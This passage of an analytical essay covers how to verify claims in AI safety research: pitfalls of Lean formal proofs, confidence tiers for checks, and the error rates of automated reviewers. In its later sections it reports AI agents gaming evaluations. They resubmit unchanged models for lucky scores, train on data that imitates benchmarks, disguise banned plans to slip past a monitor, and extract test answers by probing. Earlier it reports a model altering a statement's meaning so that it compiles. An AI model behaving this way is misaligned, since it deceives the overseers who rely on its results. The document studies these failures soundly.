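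    budget - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement is that the budget minus the spending is at least 0. The proof comes after the `:=` and cites a library theorem that every natural number is at least 0. Lean accepts the proof, and it is valid.

But the theorem doesn't rule out overspending. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. If an agent with a budget of 2 spends 3, the theorem still holds, because 0 ≥ 0. With integers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and nobody could have proved the statement.

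*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports real cases of this in collections of formal problems. Division can mislead in a similar way, because Lean defines 2/0 as 0.

Other misstatements make a theorem false. These are less dangerous than mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, because no proof of a false statement will pass. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

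### What a reviewer still has to check

**The formal statement matches the claim.** In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed it did. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) documents a subtler mismatch, in which the formal proof covers only one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

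**The definitions are right.** *Beyond Correctness* also describes a file that defined a special kind of number simply as `True`, so that every number qualified. Such a definition compiles without errors. Finding the definitions that matter can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. A tool in *Lean Atlas* (2026) helps somewhat by picking out the definitions that can change a theorem's meaning and hiding those used only in its proof.

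The reviewer has to check that the proof has no gaps or extra axioms. An author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and have the proof cite it, but the reviewer can see this in the list of axioms. The reviewer also has to compile the code, preferably in an isolated environment, since AI-written code could in principle delete files.

A machine-checked proof doesn't establish that its assumptions hold in the real system. Suppose the corrected budget theorem shows that spending stays within the budget if the agent first checks each payment against the remaining money. The real agent has a budget of 10, has already spent 6, and processes two payments of 3 at the same moment. Each payment passes the check, because 6 + 3 is less than 10, but the total comes to 12. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this agent because it assumes that payments happen one at a time.

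#### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. It had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt independent checkers, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

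Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, draws a different lesson in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He writes that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The false proof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old, which supports using several checkers, as long as they are up to date.

Lean has since gained a stronger safeguard. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still affect it, so a second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language. With these tools, an undetected checker error is a much smaller worry than an error in the statement being proved.

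### How often formal statements are wrong

Measured error rates vary widely, depending on who or what wrote the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months, and mathematicians reviewed each one in depth, but AI audits still found mistakes in 11 (22%). In another seven cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The team fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody had found more by October.

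*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how well AI translates 227 textbook statements into Lean. An agent running on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and at least two of three human reviewers judged 54 of those wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. One was supposed to state that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

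Letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages helped, but it also led to many of the mistranslations. Without any tools, 54 of the model's translations compiled, and the judges rejected nine of those. With error messages, 203 compiled, and the judges rejected 76. The model had often made the code compile by changing its meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated about 95% of the statements into code that compiled on the first attempt, without tools. A later AI review found only four real errors among the 54 translations that a judge had rejected, but nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate is unknown. The models may also have seen these textbooks in training, and an alignment paper with new definitions is probably harder to translate.

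The most worrying result for a reviewer comes from *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Some wrong steps would not compile, so the system quietly corrected them, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. An automated reviewer that does this will tend to prove a repaired version of a faulty claim and then mark the original as supported.

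A similar problem affects whole proofs. OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two proofs don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but a reviewer can't use it to mark the written argument as correct.

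One useful test is to try to prove something that should be false. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this to problems with a single right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges had both rated 17 of these as faithful, but reversed their verdicts when told that two answers had been proved. In the budget example, a reviewer could try a budget of 2 and spending of 3.

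### The Riemann hypothesis

The best case for formal proof is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only about twenty lines that a person needs to understand, covering the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems. The main statement concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The statement is that if the function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

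Even this short statement nearly went wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built the definition and describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis didn't exclude 1, which two other mathematicians noticed. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The actual value is about −0.977, so the omission made no difference.

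In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, they declared full confidence in it. They had checked four things:

- The statement was Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. They confirmed that the two matched.
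- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's kernel, con-leche and con-ron. The export is inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of checks run with Claude Code. The proof used only the three standard axioms, and its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out anyone having altered a definition to make the theorem easier. An older version of the proof checker con-leche could not handle one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection, and a newer version accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

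These checks settle the claim because it is purely mathematical. Its hypothesis concerns only numbers, so there is no real system that might violate its assumptions.

### Mathematics without a formal proof

Most published theorems have no formal proof, but AI can still look for counterexamples, which are explicit cases where a theorem fails. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports a survey that did this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and searched for counterexamples to them.

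| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks the improvement probably came about because some authors now run an AI check before posting. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, whose errors may be harder for an AI to find. The 1.5% is only two papers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5%.

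If Gehrunger's explanation is right, an automated check that finds no errors is now weaker evidence that a paper is correct than it used to be. A paper whose authors have already fixed everything a model can find will pass a second check by a similar model, whatever errors remain. A counterexample is still as strong as it was, because anyone can work through it.

Numerical software can also appear to prove more than it does. PEPit, a program that calculates worst-case guarantees for optimization methods, passes each problem to a solver, which returns a number and a status showing whether it succeeded. In one of the audits Udell describes, the AI auditor reported that PEPit recorded the status but checked only that a number existed before returning it. A user could therefore receive a warning and an apparently normal bound after the solver had failed. Udell's lesson that "a number is not automatically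 a certificate" holds even if this unconfirmed finding is wrong. The program should accept only certain statuses, test the solution against stated error tolerances, and label anything else as uncertified.

### Formal results about alignment

Alignment theory already has some machine-checked results. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies a method in which one AI carries out a long task and another can challenge any step, so that a person has to judge only a little of the work. A Lean proof covers one of the paper's main theorems, but with a slightly different procedure and different constants. The paper discloses this and advises readers to trust the Lean constants.

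The theorem treats human judgment as a source that the procedure can consult. A Lean proof of the theorem cannot establish whether it applies to a trained AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists several open questions about this, including whether realistic training would produce the behavior in the theory, whether people make systematic errors as judges, and how far honest answers lead to aligned actions.

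Some papers make such assumptions easy to find. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), about coding agents that improve themselves, has Lean proofs for its main results. Where a result depends on statistics, the Lean version includes the statistical part as an explicit assumption, which the paper's tables identify. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models human oversight of AI, makes clear that its 17 formal theorems cover only one layer of the argument. The theorems need no axioms, but that is not evidence that people and AI systems behave as the model assumes.

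*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) claims more than its proof supports. It formalizes the classic theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. The paper presents this as a foundation for AI alignment "with mathematical guarantees". But the theorem doesn't show that any actual AI meets the conditions, and an agent could meet them all while wanting something terrible.

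### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to go further and prove that AI systems are safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several approaches, many of them associated with Dalrymple and colleagues. Developers would specify what the system must do, model how it affects the world, and prove that it meets the specification, or does so with a known probability. Another approach is to extract what an AI has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. This would work for only some skills. For example, a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that captures how they recognize their mother.

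The case for formal proof is strongest in computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that contain them. A proof that an agent can't reach certain files covers every action in the formal model, including those no tester thought of. AI coding agents could also make such proofs much easier to produce. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk.

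Critics doubt that this extends to AI behavior in general. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. "Safe" also means different things in a hospital and on a battlefield. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that a guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world it is based on.

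*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some cases that do comply with a policy, once they are complex enough. Developers could still work within this limit by using only the systems they can certify, though those systems might be less capable.

The main disagreement is about how accurate the model of the world can be. Engineers designed the rules for file access, so they can describe them almost exactly and test the description. No comparable model exists for what happens when an AI advises millions of people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives formal results about agents that accept correction and shutdown, but says the remaining challenge is to learn accurate proxies for the values in the theory. That challenge is about training and data, and the critics seem right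 that proofs alone won't solve it.

When a paper includes a formal proof, the review should quote the formal statement and list its assumptions about the AI system. The proof reaches the top check level for that statement only. Under the ceiling rule, any claim about a real system needs a separate verdict. In the original budget theorem, the fact that natural numbers are never negative would get a very high tier, while the claim about the agent would remain "unverified".

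## Rules for assigning a tier

The procedure below assigns each completed check one of five confidence tiers: very low, low, moderate, high or very high. It is a proposal, not a published standard. It follows GRADE in starting at a level and adjusting it for stated reasons, and it takes its verdicts from FactReview. The starting tiers and most of the adjustments are inferred from evidence about how each kind of check fails.

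1. Write down one claim, including any threshold and any limit on where it applies.
2. Choose the verdict. If it is "unverified", give the reason and stop, because there is nothing to put in a tier.
3. Find the highest check level that the reviewer completed on this claim. Textual review starts at low, audit at moderate, recomputation at high and formal proof at very high.
4. If the verdict is "supported" and the claim's ceiling is below that level, start from the ceiling instead.
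5. Lower the tier by one level for a serious problem with the check and by two for a very serious one.
6. Raise it by one or two levels if the review contains evidence that anyone can confirm directly.
7. Record the verdict, the tier and the reason for every change.

For example, if an audit confirms the learning rate reported in a paper, its tier starts at moderate but can rise to very high, because anyone can open the same file and read the number. The tier of a textual review that quotes two contradictory sentences can rise in the same way, even though the review's verdict is "flawed".

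### Choosing the verdict

Yue and colleagues call a claim "flawed" if it has a problem that no reasonable explanation could resolve. They call it "questioned" if a reply from the paper's authors could settle the doubt, or if the evidence on each side is equally strong. A claim is "supported" only if the evidence covers everything the claim states, and "unverified" if there is too little evidence for any other verdict.

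People can apply these labels fairly consistently. Two annotators independently labeled 500 claims, working from written guidelines and a list of claims. They agreed on 82.6% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.757, far above the figures for RoB 2. Graduate students who had to find the claims themselves gave the same verdict as FactReview only 61.5% of the time.

FactReview uses a gate to decide how much evidence a claim needs to be rated "supported". Here, *m* is the number of checks that apply to the claim, and *n* is the number that return enough supporting evidence. The brackets in the table mean rounding up.

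| Gate | Rule for "supported" | Checks needed if four apply | Coverage | False support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | n ≥ 1 | 1 | 84.7% | 10.4% |
| Moderate | n ≥ ⌈2m/3⌉ | 3 | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Strict | n = m | 4 | Lower still | Lower still |

If no checks apply, the claim stays unverified. At every gate, a claim also cannot be "supported" if a contradiction is unresolved or the claim is broader than its evidence. When only one or two checks apply, the moderate and strict gates are identical.

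Moving from the lenient gate to the moderate one prevented about 110 false verdicts of "supported" across the 300 papers, but also about 286 correct ones. That seems a good trade for safety research, where a false "supported" does more damage than an "unverified". But the gate counts every check equally, so a claim can pass three checks out of four when the missing one is the only check that could have exposed the error. The tier partly makes up for this, since it depends on which check the reviewer completed.

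An ordinary program should apply these rules, not a language model. In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then assigns the verdict. When Yue and colleagues had a language model assign the verdicts instead, using the same claims and evidence and the complete rules, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of faulty or doubtful claims caught fell from 76.4% to 71.3%. Coverage rose from 77.6% to 80.9%. The model therefore supported about 130 more sound claims and about 170 more faulty or doubtful ones.

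The program with the lenient gate did better than the model on both coverage and false support, so the model wasn't just using a looser standard. A newer model might follow the rules more faithfully, but a program costs almost nothing to run and applies them the same way every time. A script should likewise assign the tier, using judgments that a person or a model records, such as "tested three of ten methods".

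"Unverified" is not a mild form of "flawed". Working alone, the graduate students gave that verdict to 53.6% of the claims they found, so a reader who took it as a criticism would doubt more than half of them. Similarly, cTuning, which publishes instructions for people who review research code, says it may be impossible to award its badge for reproduced results to every project, because some experiments take weeks or months to rerun. A reader who treated a missing badge as a bad sign would penalize authors for doing experiments that take a long time to rerun.

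### Reasons to lower the tier

Under the matching rule, a run on a different dataset, metric or model isn't evidence for the claim. A run with smaller differences is still evidence, but weaker. In a proposal for code-first peer review, Jienan Chen argues that code that runs only after substantial repair by an AI should not get the same status as code that runs directly. The repaired program is partly the reviewer's own work, so a matching result is weaker evidence about what the authors ran.

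**The check covers only part of the claim.** This can matter a great deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training on correct labels. On data about which chat responses people prefer, the agents reached 0.97, while the best method that two of the researchers tuned over seven days reached 0.23.

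The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. Both worked on math, but one failed on coding. A reviewer who tested only math would have wrongly supported the claim that both methods carry over to new tasks. When a check covers only part of a claim, the reviewer can lower the tier, but narrowing the claim to what was checked is usually more informative.

**Repeated reviews disagree.** An important claim should get several independent runs of the same reviewer. If some runs return "supported" and others "questioned", the tier should drop by one level. If they range from "supported" to "flawed", the verdict itself should become "questioned" until somebody finds the cause. A few runs can easily miss disagreement. If a reviewer gives a different verdict 20% of the time, three runs will reveal a disagreement only 48% of the time, and ten runs 89% of the time.

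**When the reviewer runs on the same model as the author**, both may overlook the same mistakes. This matters only where the result depends on the reviewer's judgment. A training run produces the same score whichever model launched it, and Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way.

**The tier should drop by one level if the authors chose what the reviewer saw, and by two if the reviewer knows that runs are missing.** It need not drop if an outside system logged every run. In one extreme case in the study by Wen and colleagues, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this. An auditor who received only the files for the final model would have found nothing wrong.

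Each problem should count only once. The gap between a proxy and real safety already sets the claim's ceiling, so it shouldn't also lower the tier. Weaknesses in the study, such as a small sample, should affect the verdict but not the tier.

### The automated-researcher study, claim by claim

Chen's proposal puts these judgments on one page, in a claim-evidence table with columns for the claim, the evidence from running the code, a caveat and a status. The example is an imaginary paper about scheduling network traffic. The claim that the method reduces delays is "scoped", because the tests used only synthetic traffic. The claim that it maintains throughput when data is lost is "partial", because one comparison method failed at the highest loss rate. The claim that it works in real 5G networks is "unsupported", because none of the files test it.

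The caveat column is the best feature because it forces the reviewer to state the limits of the evidence. But "unsupported" is a poor label, because a reader could take it to mean that the method fails on 5G networks when nobody has tested it there. Under the procedure here, the claim that the method works on 5G networks would be "unverified".

The table below applies the procedure to the four claims discussed earlier from the study of AI agents that devised training methods. For the second claim, the automated reviewer is the study's own monitor. For the other three, it is a hypothetical reviewer that has read the paper and its appendix but not the code. The last column shows the result if the further check succeeds.

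| Claim | Evidence so far | Caveat | Verdict and tier | After a further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top method beats the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures | The paper reports this result | For two failures, the hidden test is another part of a benchmark the agents optimized | Unverified | Retrain all ten: supported, high |
| The written method matches the code | A monitor compared the two before each training run | The monitor probably runs on the model that wrote the code | Supported, low | Audit with an unrelated model: supported, moderate |
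| The best AI method beats the best human idea on seven failures | The paper reports this result and warns of a bias | The AI score is the best of about 150 | Questioned, moderate | Retrain the winners with new seeds: supported, high |
| Automating this kind of research may soon be practical | The argument in the paper | It depends on the first claim and on proxies | Unverified | Retrain all ten: supported, low |

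Three checks apply to the first claim: reading the paper, inspecting the code and retraining the models. The reviewer has completed only one of them, so the claim does not pass the moderate gate, which requires two. The two failures in the caveat are power seeking and privacy violation. A reviewer who retrained only three of the ten methods could mark the claim about those three as supported at high, or the claim about all ten as supported at moderate.

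The monitor in the second row actually audited every method, so its verdict starts at moderate. The only deduction is for the shared model, because the monitor that enforced the rules ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues probably used that model for the audit too.

The tier in the third row is higher than a textual review would normally earn because the doubt comes from the paper itself, and anyone can confirm it by reading the sentence. Another reason for doubt is that on three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost capability and scored above zero, so the AI methods had very little to beat.

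The fourth claim can't be graded above low, because textual review is the strongest check available for it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Most companies would want to know that before using such a method.

### How other ladders compare

Computing and security already have ordered levels of this kind. ACM, a professional society for computing, awards badges to research code and data. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the leading AI companies.

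| Ladder | Level | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| ACM badges | Available | The authors' files are in a permanent public archive |
| | Functional | The files are documented, consistent and complete, and they run |
| | Reusable | The files also meet a higher standard for reuse |
| | Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' files |
| Common Criteria | EAL1 | Testers checked that the product's functions work |
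| | EAL2 to EAL4 | Increasingly methodical testing and review of the design |
| | EAL5 and EAL6 | A partly formal description or verification of the design, plus testing |
| | EAL7 | A formally verified design, plus testing |
| AI Assurance Levels | AAL-1 | A few weeks of tests on one system found no glaring problems |
| | AAL-2 | Months of direct evidence support the conclusion, assuming no active deception |
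| | AAL-3 | Years of full access make the conclusion highly likely to be true |
| | AAL-4 | Continuous checks would catch even determined deception |

The ACM badges are the closest to the check levels, but they apply to a paper's files or its main results, not to individual claims. OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages, awards the lowest badge, "Available", without evaluating the files. ACM swapped the definitions of "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" in 2020 to match other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. The definition of "Results Reproduced" that sysartifacts' *Badges* quotes from the current policy therefore belonged to "Results Replicated" on older papers. Anyone who publishes tiers should attach a version number to the rules.

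Common Criteria levels measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product against a written list of security claims. A higher level doesn't mean the product is more secure, and even a high-level evaluation can leave out the threat a buyer cares about if the list is modest. Confidence tiers have the same limitation. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

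The AI Assurance Levels differ most from the check levels in how they treat dishonesty. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was feasible yet. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the top levels several million dollars a year.

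The check levels have no such scale. If authors invent a dataset and a reviewer reruns the analysis on it, the numbers will match and the verdict will start at high. Each entry should therefore state what the reviewer took on trust, such as that the data is genuine. Brundage and colleagues similarly list what each level can't detect. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, which would suit tests of AI models that companies update without notice.

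### Authors will aim at the tiers

Any published standard gives authors a target. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering looks for basic problems, such as fake citations or stated results that the authors' own code doesn't produce. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as preregistration or successful replication to judge how good the science is.

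Hullman objects to epistemic filtering because no fixed set of signals reliably identifies good science. A false result can still replicate. If test data leaked into a model's training, for instance, the model will beat its rivals every time somebody reruns the comparison. Rewarding a signal also draws effort away from work that nobody measures, such as better theory. Having a human make the final decision doesn't solve this. If a tool's developers can't explain what a flag means for a paper's quality, reviewers are unlikely to know either, and busy people tend to rely too much on whatever a system shows them. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman adds that checks "become policy levers" once they are part of the reviewing system.

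In alignment research, narrow numerical claims can reach the high tier, but a claim that a system is safe usually can't rise above the low tier. If a conference rewarded high tiers, researchers would probably produce more benchmark scores and spend less time checking whether the benchmarks measure safety.

AI authors already try to game automated standards. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, which is encouraging, but these are only the attempts that the monitor caught.

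Wen and colleagues saw more inventive cheating. Some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks. An author who can resubmit a paper to the same automated reviewer many times has a similar opportunity.

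One reply is to make real checks more common, so that polishing the surface of a paper pays less. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this choice. A researcher puts a share *e* of their effort into getting things right and the rest into looking good. With probability *q*, the reviewers carry out a decisive check. The researcher's payoff is

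f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e),

where f(e) is the reward for sound work and γ measures how well polish pays when nobody checks. To take an invented case, let f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3. If reviewers check 80% of claims, the researcher does best by putting 70% of their effort into sound work. If they check half, the best share is 25%. If they check 20%, it is zero. Cheap automated checks could therefore improve behavior even among authors who care only about acceptance.

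However, the model assumes that a check is decisive, and Hullman argues that many aren't. You et al. partly allow for this by dividing the cost of a check by how decisive it is. Rerunning an honesty benchmark costs little but does almost nothing to settle whether an AI model is honest, so its effective cost is very high. The reply therefore works for numerical claims and theorems but not for inferences from a proxy to safety.

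The best protection for that inference is to keep tiers out of acceptance decisions. A tier describes a check, and a good paper on a hard question may contain little that anyone can check well. After submission, editors can also pick claims at random to recompute, and they can use some tests that the authors haven't seen. These measures would make gaming harder but wouldn't end it. Hullman thinks any automated reviewer can be gamed, but doesn't want to ban them.

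Hullman asks developers to state what each signal measures, what it is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, and how it could fail or change authors' behavior. For the rule that recomputation starts at high, the statement could look like this:

- **Signal:** a new run gives the published number, within a margin set beforehand.
- **What it indicates:** the described procedure really does produce that number.
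- **Decision:** whether to rely on the number in later work.
- **Failure:** leaked test data or a flawed measure gives the same number every time.
- **Misreading:** a reader takes "high" to mean that the model is safe.
- **Effect on authors:** they favor experiments that are cheap to rerun.

Naming the target matters because the same information can help answer one question but not another. In an analysis based on psychology studies, Hullman found that knowing whether a result had replicated helped identify results with a strong signal relative to the noise, but added nothing to judging whether the original study had the direction of the effect right.

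### Why not just list the checks?

Instead of assigning a tier, a reviewer could list what it did, for example that it read the paper and opened the analysis script but couldn't get the data. A list would distinguish cases that a tier combines. "Moderate" might mean a clean audit or a rerun of three experiments out of ten, which leave readers with very different doubts. A list would also avoid lowering a tier step by step, a method that resembles the summary scores that misled readers of medical trials.

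The order of the levels can also mislead. When Yue and colleagues removed FactReview's check of experimental design, which involves only reading, false support across the 300 papers rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. Removing code execution had a much smaller effect on the 28 papers with code, though partly because only eight of them gave usable results. A reviewer that reran an experiment without checking its design might deserve less trust than one that checked the design without rerunning the experiment.

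But a list leaves each reader to reach an overall judgment, and even trained raters disagree about that. Lists are no harder to game, either. You et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with the conference's checklist but could be fooled by made-up justifications. A shared checklist also works less well than checks chosen to suit each paper's claims. In a test on 60 papers, FactReview's false-support rate was 9.1% with a shared checklist and 7.2% with chosen checks.

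For a single claim that matters, the list is better than the tier, and anyone about to rely on the claim should read it, so a review should never show a tier without its list. The tier is more useful for sorting the hundred or more claims in a typical paper, and it makes accuracy easier to measure. Four check levels and five possible reasons for lowering the tier already give 128 combinations, so most lists would occur too rarely to measure how often their verdicts are right. With only five tiers, that measurement is feasible. If verdicts at high turned out to be right no more often than verdicts at low, reviewers should drop the tiers and keep the lists.

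## What probability a tier deserves, for one claim and for many

A tier is only a label until somebody attaches a probability to it. That probability depends on how well the reviewer separates sound claims from faulty ones, and on how many of the claims were sound to begin with. The likelihood ratio measures how well the reviewer separates them. For a verdict of "supported", it is

likelihood ratio = coverage / false support rate,

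which is how many times more often the reviewer gives this verdict to a sound claim than to a faulty one. To use the ratio, a reader turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The invented reviewer from the beginning had coverage of 75% and a false support rate of 30%, so its ratio was 2.5. Of the 100 claims it judged, 80 were sound, so the odds that a claim was sound were 80 to 20, or 4. A verdict of "supported" raises those odds to 4 × 2.5 = 10, a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Counting gives the same answer, since 60 of the 66 claims it supported were sound.

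Every verdict has its own ratio. The same reviewer marked half of the faulty claims as "flawed" but only one sound claim in 16, so that verdict is eight times as common among faulty claims as among sound ones. It marked 20% of the faulty claims and 19% of the sound ones as "questioned or unverified", so those verdicts provide almost no evidence either way.

### Ratios for real reviewers

We can calculate ratios for real systems from the 300-paper test by Yue and colleagues, whose annotators judged 4,033 claims sound and 3,050 flawed or questioned. In the table, "Direct" is a single model call that reads the paper and judges its claims, DeepReviewer 2.0 also searches the literature, and Codex is a general coding agent with the same instructions as FactReview. The last three columns give the probability that a claim is sound after a verdict of "supported", for three starting probabilities.

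| Reviewer | Coverage | False support | Ratio | From 30% | From 60% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76.8% | 29.6% | 2.6 | 53% | 80% | 96% |
| DeepReviewer 2.0 | 73.5% | 23.4% | 3.1 | 57% | 82% | 97% |
| Codex | 81.7% | 15.3% | 5.3 | 70% | 89% | 98% |
| FactReview | 77.6% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Direct and FactReview have almost the same coverage, so nearly all of the difference between 80% and 94% comes from false support. The starting probability matters just as much. If a claim is surprising enough to start at 30%, a "supported" verdict from a single reading raises its probability to only slightly above 50%.

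A journal should therefore publish the ratio for each tier and let readers supply their own starting odds. Even the ratio changes somewhat with the type of paper. For papers ICLR had accepted, FactReview's ratio was 17.8, and only 2% of the claims it supported were faulty. For AI-generated papers, the ratio was 8.6 and fewer than half of the claims were sound, so 13% of the claims FactReview supported were faulty. A journal of AI-written research should expect results closer to those for the AI-generated papers.

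### The order of the tiers is not settled

The proposed procedure starts recomputation one tier above audit, but the evidence for this is thin. On the 28 papers with code, FactReview's likelihood ratio was about 9.6 without running the code and 12.3 with running it. If the starting probability is 60%, running the code raises the final probability only from 93.5% to 94.9%.

Other parts of the procedure mattered more. The ratio across all 300 papers fell from 11.4 to 6.3 without the check of experimental design, and to 6.5 when a language model assigned the verdicts.

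To find out how much execution helps where it works, researchers would have to report error rates separately for claims tested by a matching run. Until they do, about 80% is a reasonable probability for a "supported" verdict at the low tier when claims of that kind start at 60%, but there is no good basis for giving the moderate and high tiers different numbers.

Even the 80% needs some caution. Yue and colleagues report separate results for language, vision and general learning methods, but not for alignment, and probably few of their papers concern it. "Sound" also means only that the annotators found enough evidence, so a claim that rests on invented data could easily have counted as sound. Both rates exclude another 2,320 claims, about a quarter of the total, that the annotators marked as unverified. If FactReview marked one of these as supported, the verdict did not count as an error.

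The annotators' labels will contain some mistakes too, which matters most when the measured error rate is low. But if FactReview's false support rate were really 10%, its ratio would be 7.8 and the probability would fall only from 94% to 92%. Mistakes of this size matter much less than a badly chosen starting probability.

### How to calibrate a tier

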